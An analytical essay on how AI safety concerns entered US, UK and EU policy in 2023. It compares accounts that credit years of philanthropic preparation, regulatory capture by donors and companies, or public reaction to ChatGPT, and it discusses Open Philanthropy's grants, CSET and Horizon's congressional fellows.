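# How AI safety concerns reached government: the competing accounts of insiders and critics

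## What governments did, and what the three accounts try to explain

AI safety is work on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including loss of human control over AI systems and catastrophic misuse of them. Some people in the field believe that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Through the 2010s, AI safety was mostly the concern of a few academics, donors and technology companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), says that legislators in the late 2010s worried about biased or unethical uses of existing systems, not severe future harms. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union later took up the dangers of the most powerful AI models, all within about a year of one another.

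### From ChatGPT to the EU deal

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT, which has 100 million monthly users by early 2023.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories ask AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months.
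- 4 May: US Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. President Joe Biden drops by.
- May: The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, meets the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, publishes a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The three company heads who met Sunak all sign it.
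- 21 July: Seven American companies make voluntary commitments to the White House, among them a promise of security testing before they release new models.
- 30 October: Biden signs an executive order on AI. Developers of models more advanced than any then in existence must report their training runs and safety tests to the government.
- 1–2 November: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration on the risks of frontier AI has 29 signatories, including the US, China and the EU.
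- 8 December: EU negotiators reach a political deal on the AI Act. It covers "general-purpose AI", the EU's legal term for models usable for many tasks, and sets extra duties for the makers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The British government changed its position fastest. In a March 2023 white paper, it called specific rules for large language models "premature", and at first it wanted its new £100 million AI taskforce to secure national capabilities and wide adoption as well as safety. By June, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, Sunak had announced the summit and turned the taskforce towards safety under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind.

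Governments never focused only on extreme risks. After the May meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values alongside safety and security, and Biden's order dealt with discrimination and the treatment of workers as well as frontier models. Little of what governments did was binding. The July commitments were voluntary, the Bletchley declaration created no legal duties, and Sunak said shortly before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate". But the executive order did impose reporting duties, and the AI Act became law in 2024. The three accounts therefore need to explain why governments' attention shifted so quickly, while their requirements for companies changed more slowly and unevenly.

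### The movement and its organisations

Much of the money and many of the people in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many effective altruists accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, which gives them an obvious reason to care about extinction. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser placed the funder's work on AI risk within its longtermist portfolio.

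Four research and training organizations also matter here. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, advises Washington on technology and national security. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at Oxford, studies AI policy and trains people to enter the field. RAND is a much older American think tank that does a great deal of research for the US government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy has funded all four, as well as the Center for AI Safety. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote their history at GovAI, so although its dates are easy to check, its judgments about what mattered are those of participants.

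### Three explanations

According to the preparation account, funders and researchers saw years ahead that advanced AI would become a problem for governments, and they built up institutions, expertise and proposals. Because of that work, good help was available when officials suddenly needed it in 2023.

According to the capture account, rich donors and AI companies paid for or supplied much of the advice governments heard, and so turned policy towards their own concerns and interests. People whom AI systems were already harming had no comparable backing, and speculative problems drew attention away from theirs.

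According to the ChatGPT account, governments took up AI risks because language models had become visibly powerful and ministers, journalists and voters could try them for themselves. On this view, governments would have done so without the safety movement's earlier work, because people generally respond to a powerful and unsettling technology once they can see it.

The timeline alone cannot show which account is right, because each camp can read it as confirmation. Safety nonprofits organised both public statements, company heads met a president and a prime minister while policy was still unsettled, and everything on the list came after ChatGPT's release.

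### What counts as influence

Some of the quarrel is about the word "influence", which covers four different things.

One thing to explain is how the issue got attention, that is, how ministers and legislators came to treat it as theirs. Tantum Collins, a former White House official, described such a change in *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. He said that risks of every sort, including algorithmic discrimination, were getting more consideration in government, and that some of the existential worries fitted well with existing national security priorities, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This makes it harder to credit a single cause, because if the worries already fitted officials' priorities, officials needed less persuading, whoever did it.

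Once a government has decided to act, someone still has to propose the content of its policy: which models a rule covers, what tests developers must run, and where to set a compute threshold. A compute threshold, like the one in the EU deal, limits a rule to models trained with more than a stated number of calculations. Muehlhauser's essay describes Open Philanthropy paying for research of this general kind, along with training and advice for governments.

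Another route is supplying staff. Muehlhauser also wrote of finding and supporting capable people who wanted to work on the most consequential forms of AI, through means such as scholarships and career advice. A person who takes a government post brings a view of which problems are serious, and may keep applying it long after the original proposal is out of date.

The last is deciding whose interests are served, both in who is heard and who gains from the result. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they used the hearings to promote their own view of what AI is and what government should do about it.

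A group can have a lot of one kind of influence and almost none of another. For example, a think tank may write a clause in a bill without having helped put the bill on the agenda. The three accounts could therefore all be partly right. The ChatGPT account is most plausible as a claim about attention, and the preparation account as a claim about content and staff, while the capture account is mainly about interests.

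Each kind of influence also raises the question of counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Muehlhauser's favourite example shows how far this can differ from visible involvement. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and other researchers wrote a report for it on the danger of Soviet weapons going astray, and briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect". Later in 1991 the two senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped to draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. The resulting programme eliminated thousands of warheads.

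One of Muehlhauser's footnotes cites Carter's recollection that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have improved the bill or helped it pass sooner, but the foundations cannot claim full credit for the programme's existence.

Leicht (2024), who works in AI policy, asks the same question about AI in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. He describes the period after ChatGPT as a policy window, a short time when a problem has political attention and governments can adopt proposals that are ready. Safety groups worked hard to use it, but Leicht doubts that they made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely, partly because their campaigns left behind an organised and well-funded opposition. On that view, a group's counterfactual influence could even be negative, if winning a measure now prevents a better one later. Nobody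 can observe what would have happened without the safety groups, so any estimate has to rest on comparisons, such as with what the same governments were doing before ChatGPT.

### What counts as capture

"Capture" is a harder charge than "influence", and scholars of regulation have a fairly exact meaning for it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They say "industry" for convenience, and allow that other interests, such as unions or activists, can capture policy too. Anyone who alleges capture should, on their standard, do three things:

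1. give an account of the public interest that others could in principle show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from it and towards the special interest;
3. show that the special interest acted, with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither motive nor benefit is proof. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a murdered father whose neighbours heard him quarrelling with his son a few days before his death. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but it doesn't prove he did it.

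Access alone does not show capture, for the same reason. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three company heads met Sunak in May 2023, discussed existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one the following month. This is good evidence of access and some evidence of influence. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that the summit, or one of its results, went against the public interest. The critic would also have to account for a House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal for a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI.

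Funding does not establish influence over policy either. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,537,600 over two years for GovAI to do research and develop a "talent pipeline". We can infer that the funder wanted more people in the field and more work of the sort GovAI does, but not that any policy changed as a result, let alone for the worse. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that the funder was often unsure whether a given goal, such as tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, would lower catastrophic risk or raise it. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to distort regulation, though this is the funder's description of itself and dates from well before the decisions of 2023.

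Other writers use "capture" more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that includes any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would count a civil rights group winning an amendment as capture. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, list 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying and private meetings, and count 249 instances in 100 news articles. The count is useful for seeing which tactics reporters notice, but classifying them took a good deal of interpretation. Two annotators working separately chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the articles and settled the rest by discussion. Birhane and colleagues also state that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

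People who have looked for capture in the stricter sense have been more cautious. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on interviews early in 2024 with 17 AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most did not think that American AI policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. They feared weak rules, or none, more than the heavy rules that established firms might want to keep out newcomers. Together they named 14 different goals for AI regulation. This makes Carpenter and Moss's first requirement hard to meet, because people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about what counts as a departure from it.

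Carpenter and Moss also count influence as capture only if the interested party knowingly pushes regulation away from the public good, and they admit that this strict test may miss real cases. It would cover a company that lobbies for an exemption it knows to be harmful, but not a donor who sincerely believes that preventing extinction is good for everyone, however lopsided the resulting policy. Critics of such donors may still have a sound complaint about whose interests the policy came to serve, which they can make without proving bad faith.

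## The insiders' account: years of preparation

Funders and researchers who credit their own early work with bringing AI safety to government argue that advanced AI was bound to become a problem for governments, which would know little about it when it did. Experts need years to learn a subject and win officials' trust, they say, so someone had to pay for them before officials wanted them. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in the area in 2015. Muehlhauser's 2020 essay on its AI governance grants explains the strategy, and is better evidence of it than anything the funder has written since because it predates ChatGPT.

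The essay is about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser thought relatively few people working on AI governance shared this focus, which he found understandable because the issues were speculative and further off than most organisations plan for.

### Nunn-Lugar as the model

Muehlhauser opens with the Nunn-Lugar programme for securing Soviet nuclear weapons, which came together quickly. Shortly before Ash Carter and his colleagues published their report, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to brief Senators Nunn and Lugar. After the meeting, Carter stayed to draft the bill with three of the senators' aides. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar brought in other senators and had a consensus within three or four weeks.

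Legislators in a crisis like that have no time to commission research, so they turn to experts they can reach and use whatever plan those experts have. The obvious lesson for AI is that someone should pay for the experts and the plans in advance, but Muehlhauser uses the case only to show that governing a technology well can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He says in a footnote that he is not suggesting that AI risks resemble stray warheads, or that aggressive arms control for AI is urgent.

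The case has two weaknesses as a model for years of preparation. The first is that, in Muehlhauser's telling, the foundations funded Carter's task force because they could see that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so their money arrived during the crisis. Carter already had his expertise, and the foundation president already had access to the Senate. This supports training experts early, but it also supports waiting for the crisis and then paying good people quickly. The second weakness is that Carter knew what to ask for. Hardly anybody thought the world would be safer with Soviet warheads unguarded, whereas in 2020 people who worried about advanced AI could not agree on what governments should do.

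### A funder without a policy

Muehlhauser calls his doubt about whether a given policy would help or harm "sign uncertainty", and he uses an example to show why it matters so much to a grantmaker. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. Now suppose the chance of success is the same, but there is a 40% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but its expected benefit falls by half, to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

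A funder that reasons this way can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but it should be wary of campaigning for laws that might backfire. Open Philanthropy therefore put most of its AI governance money into research, training and institutions, which would be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. It also supported a few goals it had come to think were sound, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are safe.

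In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. He found "very little consensus" on which goals would help, or even on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier.

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founding director, argued that preparation could work without a settled plan. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where GovAI began, he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research came from the expertise, reputation and contacts that researchers acquire, and the junior people they train, rather than from its findings. He wrote that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail", but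 that trying to write one would teach people things they could use later.

Dafoe's own historical example is less encouraging than Nunn-Lugar. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee a nuclear arms race. But when governments discussed international control of the bomb in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on Soviet-American bargaining, technical details and the characters of a few officials, none of which Wells could have known. Dafoe concludes that the world needs adaptable experts whom powerful people trust. The United States had such experts in 1946, including Robert Oppenheimer, and they produced a serious plan, but it failed. The kind of preparation Dafoe recommends may improve the advice governments get without changing what they do.

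### From grants to proposals

Open Philanthropy first funded institutions. Muehlhauser lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, and estimates that 22 of them were almost entirely for it. Several recipients, including RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center, were established think tanks that officials in Washington already listened to. Committed longtermists were too few for Open Philanthropy to rely on. Muehlhauser guessed in 2021 that there were only a few thousand in the world, and said that the vast majority of his AI governance grantmaking had supported people who, as far as he knew, were not sympathetic to longtermism.

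Scholarships and fellowships came next, to bring in people early in their careers. In December 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $246,564 for a Georgetown University fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and another $239,061 in 2022. It also set up its own Technology Policy Fellowship, open to people who knew little about how Washington makes policy. The Horizon Institute later placed fellows in government in much the same way.

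With luck, some of these people would then reach advisory positions. Muehlhauser suggested that longtermists spend years earning credibility in government or industry to be useful in a possible "AI crunch time", a period of up to 20 years when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that such a period, if it came this century, would probably begin between 2025 and 2060. But governments acted sooner, and when the White House called in the AI companies in May 2023, anyone who had first taken his advice in July 2021 had less than two years' experience. Other grantees had been in contact with officials for longer. Muehlhauser mentions, for example, the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional and executive branch staff and some members of Congress.

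The last thing an adviser needs is something to propose. On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, went back to his old doubt about which policies would help and said that much had changed. He now favoured, among other things:

- a licence requirement for developing the most advanced models;
- safety tests, some of them by independent auditors;
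- government tracking of the most advanced chips;
- confidential reporting of accidents and near misses;
- a way to shut down large computing clusters in an emergency.

He wrote that he was publishing the list because recent advances had led many people to ask him for ideas. He had not come up with any of the ideas himself. As far as he knew, nobody had worked any of them out in enough detail for a government to adopt immediately, although experts had begun drafting. So when the policy window opened, the field had a stock of ideas and some people who understood them, but nothing like the bill that Carter helped to write on the day of his briefing.

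### A worked example: CSET

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, was by far the best-funded attempt to carry out the strategy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains the first grant of $55 million over five years, more than twenty times the $2.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for GovAI.

Open Philanthropy expected more frequent demands for government action on AI, and thought much would then depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It also thought American national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can contribute to an arms race. CSET was meant to give these officials careful technical advice and to prepare its staff and students for important policy jobs.

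Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. His founding team included veterans of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst. They were valuable largely because most of them would not have struck a congressional aide as members of a movement.

CSET did some of its best-known early work on computer chips. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most powerful AI models, and the supply depends on a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them. A government that can control this supply has some control over who trains such models. Muehlhauser named CSET's studies of the supply chain among the research since 2015 that had taught him most about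 AI governance. The studies were also useful to officials with no interest in extinction risk, because the same chips matter for economic and military competition with China. This supports the preparation account by explaining how longtermist money could fund research that officials in Washington wanted to read. It also makes the research's effect hard to isolate, because the United States had reasons of its own to restrict exports of advanced chips in October 2022.

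Matheny left CSET in 2021 for a White House post on technology and national security, and in 2022 he became head of RAND. His move to the White House fits the preparation account, in which a philanthropist builds an institution around an able person who is working for the president two years later. But Matheny had already been an assistant director of national intelligence, and he sat on the AI commission that Congress created in 2018, so a new administration might well have hired him if CSET had never existed. The grant probably made more difference to the younger researchers, who had no comparable experience, and to the chip studies, which might otherwise have come later or not at all.

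In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. In August 2021, after he had gone, it recommended another $38.9 million, so by then it was evidently backing CSET as an institution and not only its founder. With a smaller grant that January, its total for CSET came to about $102 million, and CSET expected the money to last through 2025.

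Open Philanthropy also recorded a worry that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might cause harm by prompting regulation too early. This seems odd in light of later accusations. The funder wanted officials to be well informed before they acted, and in 2019 it was in no hurry for them to act.

### The story in retrospect

Berger and Oehlsen, leaders of Open Philanthropy, gave the funder's account in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), after AI safety had become a subject for governments. They recall that in 2016 the organisation put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which seemed very bold at the time. Because few policies were clearly good, they say, it funded academic research, new institutions and "talent pipelines", and gave money to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it. Their account of the early years closely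 matches what Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, so they did not make up the strategy afterwards to fit events.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is more triumphant. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, titles one section "Early bets compound" and counts among the organisation's biggest wins that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", beginning "seven years before the launch of ChatGPT". His example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS was a student side project when it received its first grant of $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes.

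Berger is claiming credit for a field. He does not claim credit for Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit or the AI Act, and the same list shows that he will name laws when he thinks he can. Under housing, he writes that grantees led the way on two measures, one in New York City and one in California. Under AI he names no law at all, only "field-defining work in alignment, control, and governance". (Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and control is the attempt to keep them safe even if they do not.)

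The modest claim is easier to defend, though even "jumpstarted" is generous, because the Future of Humanity Institute had been studying catastrophic risks, including those from AI, since the 2000s. But few philanthropists funded such work in 2015, and a large, steady donor can turn a handful of researchers into a profession. Berger is also a more believable witness than most, since he spent much of that decade on global health and says he at first doubted that his colleagues' AI work was as important or tractable as they thought.

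The blogger Scott Alexander went further in November 2023, when he published a defence of effective altruism. The movement was then under attack over the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's major donors, and over the failed removal of OpenAI's chief executive. Alexander credited effective altruists with founding the field of AI safety and nurturing it until leading scientists and company heads urged policymakers to take it seriously. He added that they had helped the Biden administration with its AI measures, "probably, I have no secret knowledge". Readers on the movement's own forum objected that he had listed small successes along with large ones but left out serious possible harms, such as effective altruists' part in getting OpenAI started. One argued that people would have given money and done good work even if effective altruism had never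 existed. Alexander offered no evidence for his claim about the Biden administration, which extends the preparation account from building a field to influencing government decisions.

### Doubts within the movement

Some people who wanted the preparation account to be true have sharply criticized it. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, told an effective altruism conference in Berlin that one of the field's errors was a lack of concrete policy suggestions. He suspected that people had expected AI to advance too suddenly for governments to respond, and politics to carry on as usual until then. People who expected this would have had little reason to draft bills.

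*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash, then at the Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Akash expected them to laugh at talk of extinction, but most had no firm views and were eager for someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is. Many asked for draft legislation, which Akash did not have. Before going, Akash had consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, and the "vast majority" of those asked had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One prominent figure advised against the trip.

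If years of preparation had reached Congress, staff in those meetings would have met somebody like Akash before, and a draft would have been ready. But one commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* had the impression that the people who did approach policymakers had concentrated on the executive branch. The main American AI decisions of 2023 came from that branch, and the meetings are weaker evidence about the White House than about Congress.

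In the same discussion, one commenter said that until recently governance people had had "very few policy asks" for government, and knew of someone who was gaining influence in government but left for research because there was nothing to ask for. Another wondered whether the asks had finally appeared because the basic research was done. One person who replied mostly agreed, and took this to be Muehlhauser's view. Another thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject respectable, so officials suddenly wanted suggestions and people shared thoughts they already had. Muehlhauser's article fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, since he says people were asking him for ideas "in the wake of recent AI advances" and does not credit any breakthrough in research.

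Other insiders deny that the field had nothing to offer. The reading list *AI policy ideas* includes collections from 2020 and 2021, and between mid-2022 and early 2023 one researcher gathered 443 ideas from across the field, many of them from private documents. People who did policy work complained on the forums that they had plenty of ideas to start with. They blamed funders, who were nervous about paying people they did not know well to talk to officials and wanted more years of academic research first. In their view, the strategy was sound but the funders were too timid in carrying it out. Muehlhauser's arithmetic explains the timidity, because a grant that funds a clumsy approach to a legislator can do harm.

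Before ChatGPT, many of the people most frightened of AI thought that governments would never respond usefully. In a later forum exchange, an OpenAI researcher called this a serious mistake, and said that safety people in Washington had been too slow to speak plainly once ChatGPT changed what they could say. One former pessimist partly agreed, saying he had wrongly assumed that AI would arrive without anything alarming enough to disturb ordinary politics. But he still disliked the way effective altruists had sought positions of influence before they knew what to do with them.

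The OpenAI researcher also conceded that people tend to take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of very capable AI. If so, the wave of interest in regulation probably could not have come before ChatGPT, however hard anyone worked. Ngo (2025), in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, similarly argues that over the longer run, concern spreads through machine learning and then through the US government as AI becomes more powerful. He compares the safety community to "first responders", who are important at the start but will make a mess if they try to do the whole job. In this more modest version of the preparation account, the early workers did not create the emergency, and others would have come eventually, but for a while they were the people who had some training.

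Defenders reasonably reply that people who already had government jobs and contacts were well placed to join new AI teams when these formed, even if their earlier work was only loosely related. They also reasonably argue that people who help write an executive order usually cannot talk about it, so the public record understates what they did. This second argument may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and someone who contributed nothing could give the same explanation.

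### Long shots and lists of successes

Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based giving". It backs many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed on a large scale. This is a reasonable way to give money, but it makes the giver's own list of successes weak evidence.

A donor might fund 100 small organisations that would all have found the money elsewhere. If ten of them flourish, the donor can truthfully report that it was there early and that ten of its grantees now lead their field, even though its money made no difference. A donor whose money was decisive in all ten cases could publish the same report. To tell the two apart, readers would need to know what would have happened to the ten without the donor's money. Knowing what happened to the other 90 would at least show how often the donor's grantees succeed.

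A further difficulty is that the whole field of AI safety grew after 2022. ChatGPT made companies, governments and students want safety expertise, so almost any competent organisation that already existed was likely to expand. MATS would probably have grown in those years whoever had paid for its first cohort. Its alumni figure is also hard to interpret, because MATS accepts only 4–7% of applicants, and people who can pass such a selection and want to work in AI safety might have entered the field without it. Coefficient Giving concedes that many of its most important grantees did not look promising at the start, which makes it harder to credit the results to its foresight about particular projects rather than its willingness to spend on a neglected subject.

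The Nunn-Lugar example has the same defect. Muehlhauser picked it because it was a famous success, and we do not hear about the foundation reports that senators ignored. A fairer test of Open Philanthropy's effect on its field would follow the applicants it nearly funded and see how many prospered without it. The most convincing evidence of its effect on policy would be a provision that officials took from a researcher it had supported, at a time when nobody else was offering them anything similar.

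## The capture account in the press: donors, fellows and conflicts of interest

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Open Philanthropy had long said it wanted to train people for government work, so the report partly confirmed the preparation account. But the critics in Politico's report thought a donor with strong opinions and ties to AI companies had a conflict of interest when it paid for legislators' advisers.

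### Fellows in Congress

Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI, with help from Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each of those three had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing scheme for AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in writing AI rules.

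All of this was legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert seems too strong, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and the Horizon Institute, which placed the fellows, publishes profiles of them. But readers of a draft bill could not tell from its text who had paid the staff who worked on it.

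The critics had two complaints that are easy to confuse. One was that the fellows would spread their funder's beliefs, leading Congress to worry about remote dangers and neglect present ones. The other was that the fellows would protect AI companies. Evidence for one complaint is not necessarily evidence for the other, because a fellow who sincerely feared extinction might write rules that the companies hated.

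### From donor to law

Both complaints rest on the same chain of reasoning:

1. Open Philanthropy has views about AI policy and ties to AI companies.
2. It pays for people who work in government.
3. Those people shape bills and other official drafts.
4. The drafts serve the funder's aims or the companies' interests.

The ties between funders and AI companies were real. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, got a seat on its board. Karnofsky is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a shareholder in the company. Open Philanthropy publishes a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which covers how its staff investigate and recommend grants, and Karnofsky later gave the marriage as a reason for making his role in funding decisions less ambiguous.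 It was fair for outsiders to ask about these ties, and one commenter on the effective altruists' own forum called it a very reasonable point to raise.

Open Philanthropy set up Horizon's fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), The Chronicle of Philanthropy's interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%) of this. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage money for donors whom the filings need not name. So Horizon is right that it has many funders, but outsiders cannot work out how much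 of its money comes from effective altruists.

The reporting gives much less evidence of the fellows' effect on the drafts. Lazzaro writes that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy", but names no clause that a fellow wrote and no decision that a senator changed on a fellow's advice. Blumenthal's licensing plan is the most suggestive case, because OpenAI favoured licensing and his fellow had just left OpenAI. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee in person that May, so the company did not need a fellow to convey the idea.

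The fellows probably had some effect on drafts, though, because advising on drafts is a large part of what congressional staff do. Open Philanthropy said in its review of 2023 that some of its grantees had contributed to the British summit and to Biden's executive order. One grantee, RAND, says its researchers gave technical help with the order when policymakers asked for it. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in the spring of 2023 and another $10.5 million later, both to spend at Jason Matheny's discretion, and Matheny put part of each gift into a training programme in technology policy. A year after the order, Senator Ted Cruz asked Matheny in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) what RAND's role in the order had been.

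People openly disputed the last step of the capture account, that the proposed rules would benefit the leading AI companies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Politico that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not their smaller rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's White House, replied that limits on who may build "risky" AI would favour today's leaders. Both were predicting the effects of rules that did not yet exist, so reporters could not establish who was right.

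### Horizon's defence

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not tell its fellows what to think or do. It gives them about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. The fellows then talk to offices and think tanks that might want them, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for a year or two of full-time work. The fellow and the host decide what that work is. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who had studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia, and how to audit AI tools for equity. One had helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Horizon also says that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for their beliefs, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes.

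If this is accurate, Open Philanthropy doesn't send instructions to Senate offices. But it wouldn't need to if the people who hear about a fellowship, apply for it and do well in its interviews mostly share its concerns already. Zwetsloot had worked briefly for OpenAI and then helped to launch CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. People with that background would probably recruit partly through people they knew, even if they were careful not to select fellows for their beliefs.

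However, the host offices also choose which fellows to take. A senator's chief of staff can turn down a fellow who seems to have an agenda, or ignore one who shows an agenda later. As for fellows from AI companies, Zwetsloot said that some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there. This is plausible and fits the many public warnings from people who have left AI companies. But comparing fellows' views with those of other technical staff in Congress would provide better evidence than Horizon's assurances or its critics' suspicions.

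Horizon also argues that government badly needs people who understand AI. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, less than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Founders Pledge is hardly neutral, since it advises donors and recommends Horizon to them. But Cruz, a critic of the safety movement, has also said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. By Founders Pledge's count, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, and all who had finished were still in policy or public service. Donors will see this as success, but to a critic it means that staff chosen by a private foundation can stay in the field after its funding ends.

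### Chips, and a new set of critics

The most specific allegations about drafting came two years later, in the conservative Washington Examiner. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at fellows who had worked on export controls, which limit the advanced chips American firms may sell to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. Horizon's profiles described one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls" and another, at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, as studying what the controls could do about combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government.

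The Examiner then turned to Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office to draft letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The Examiner asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the GAIN AI Act, but it did not respond.

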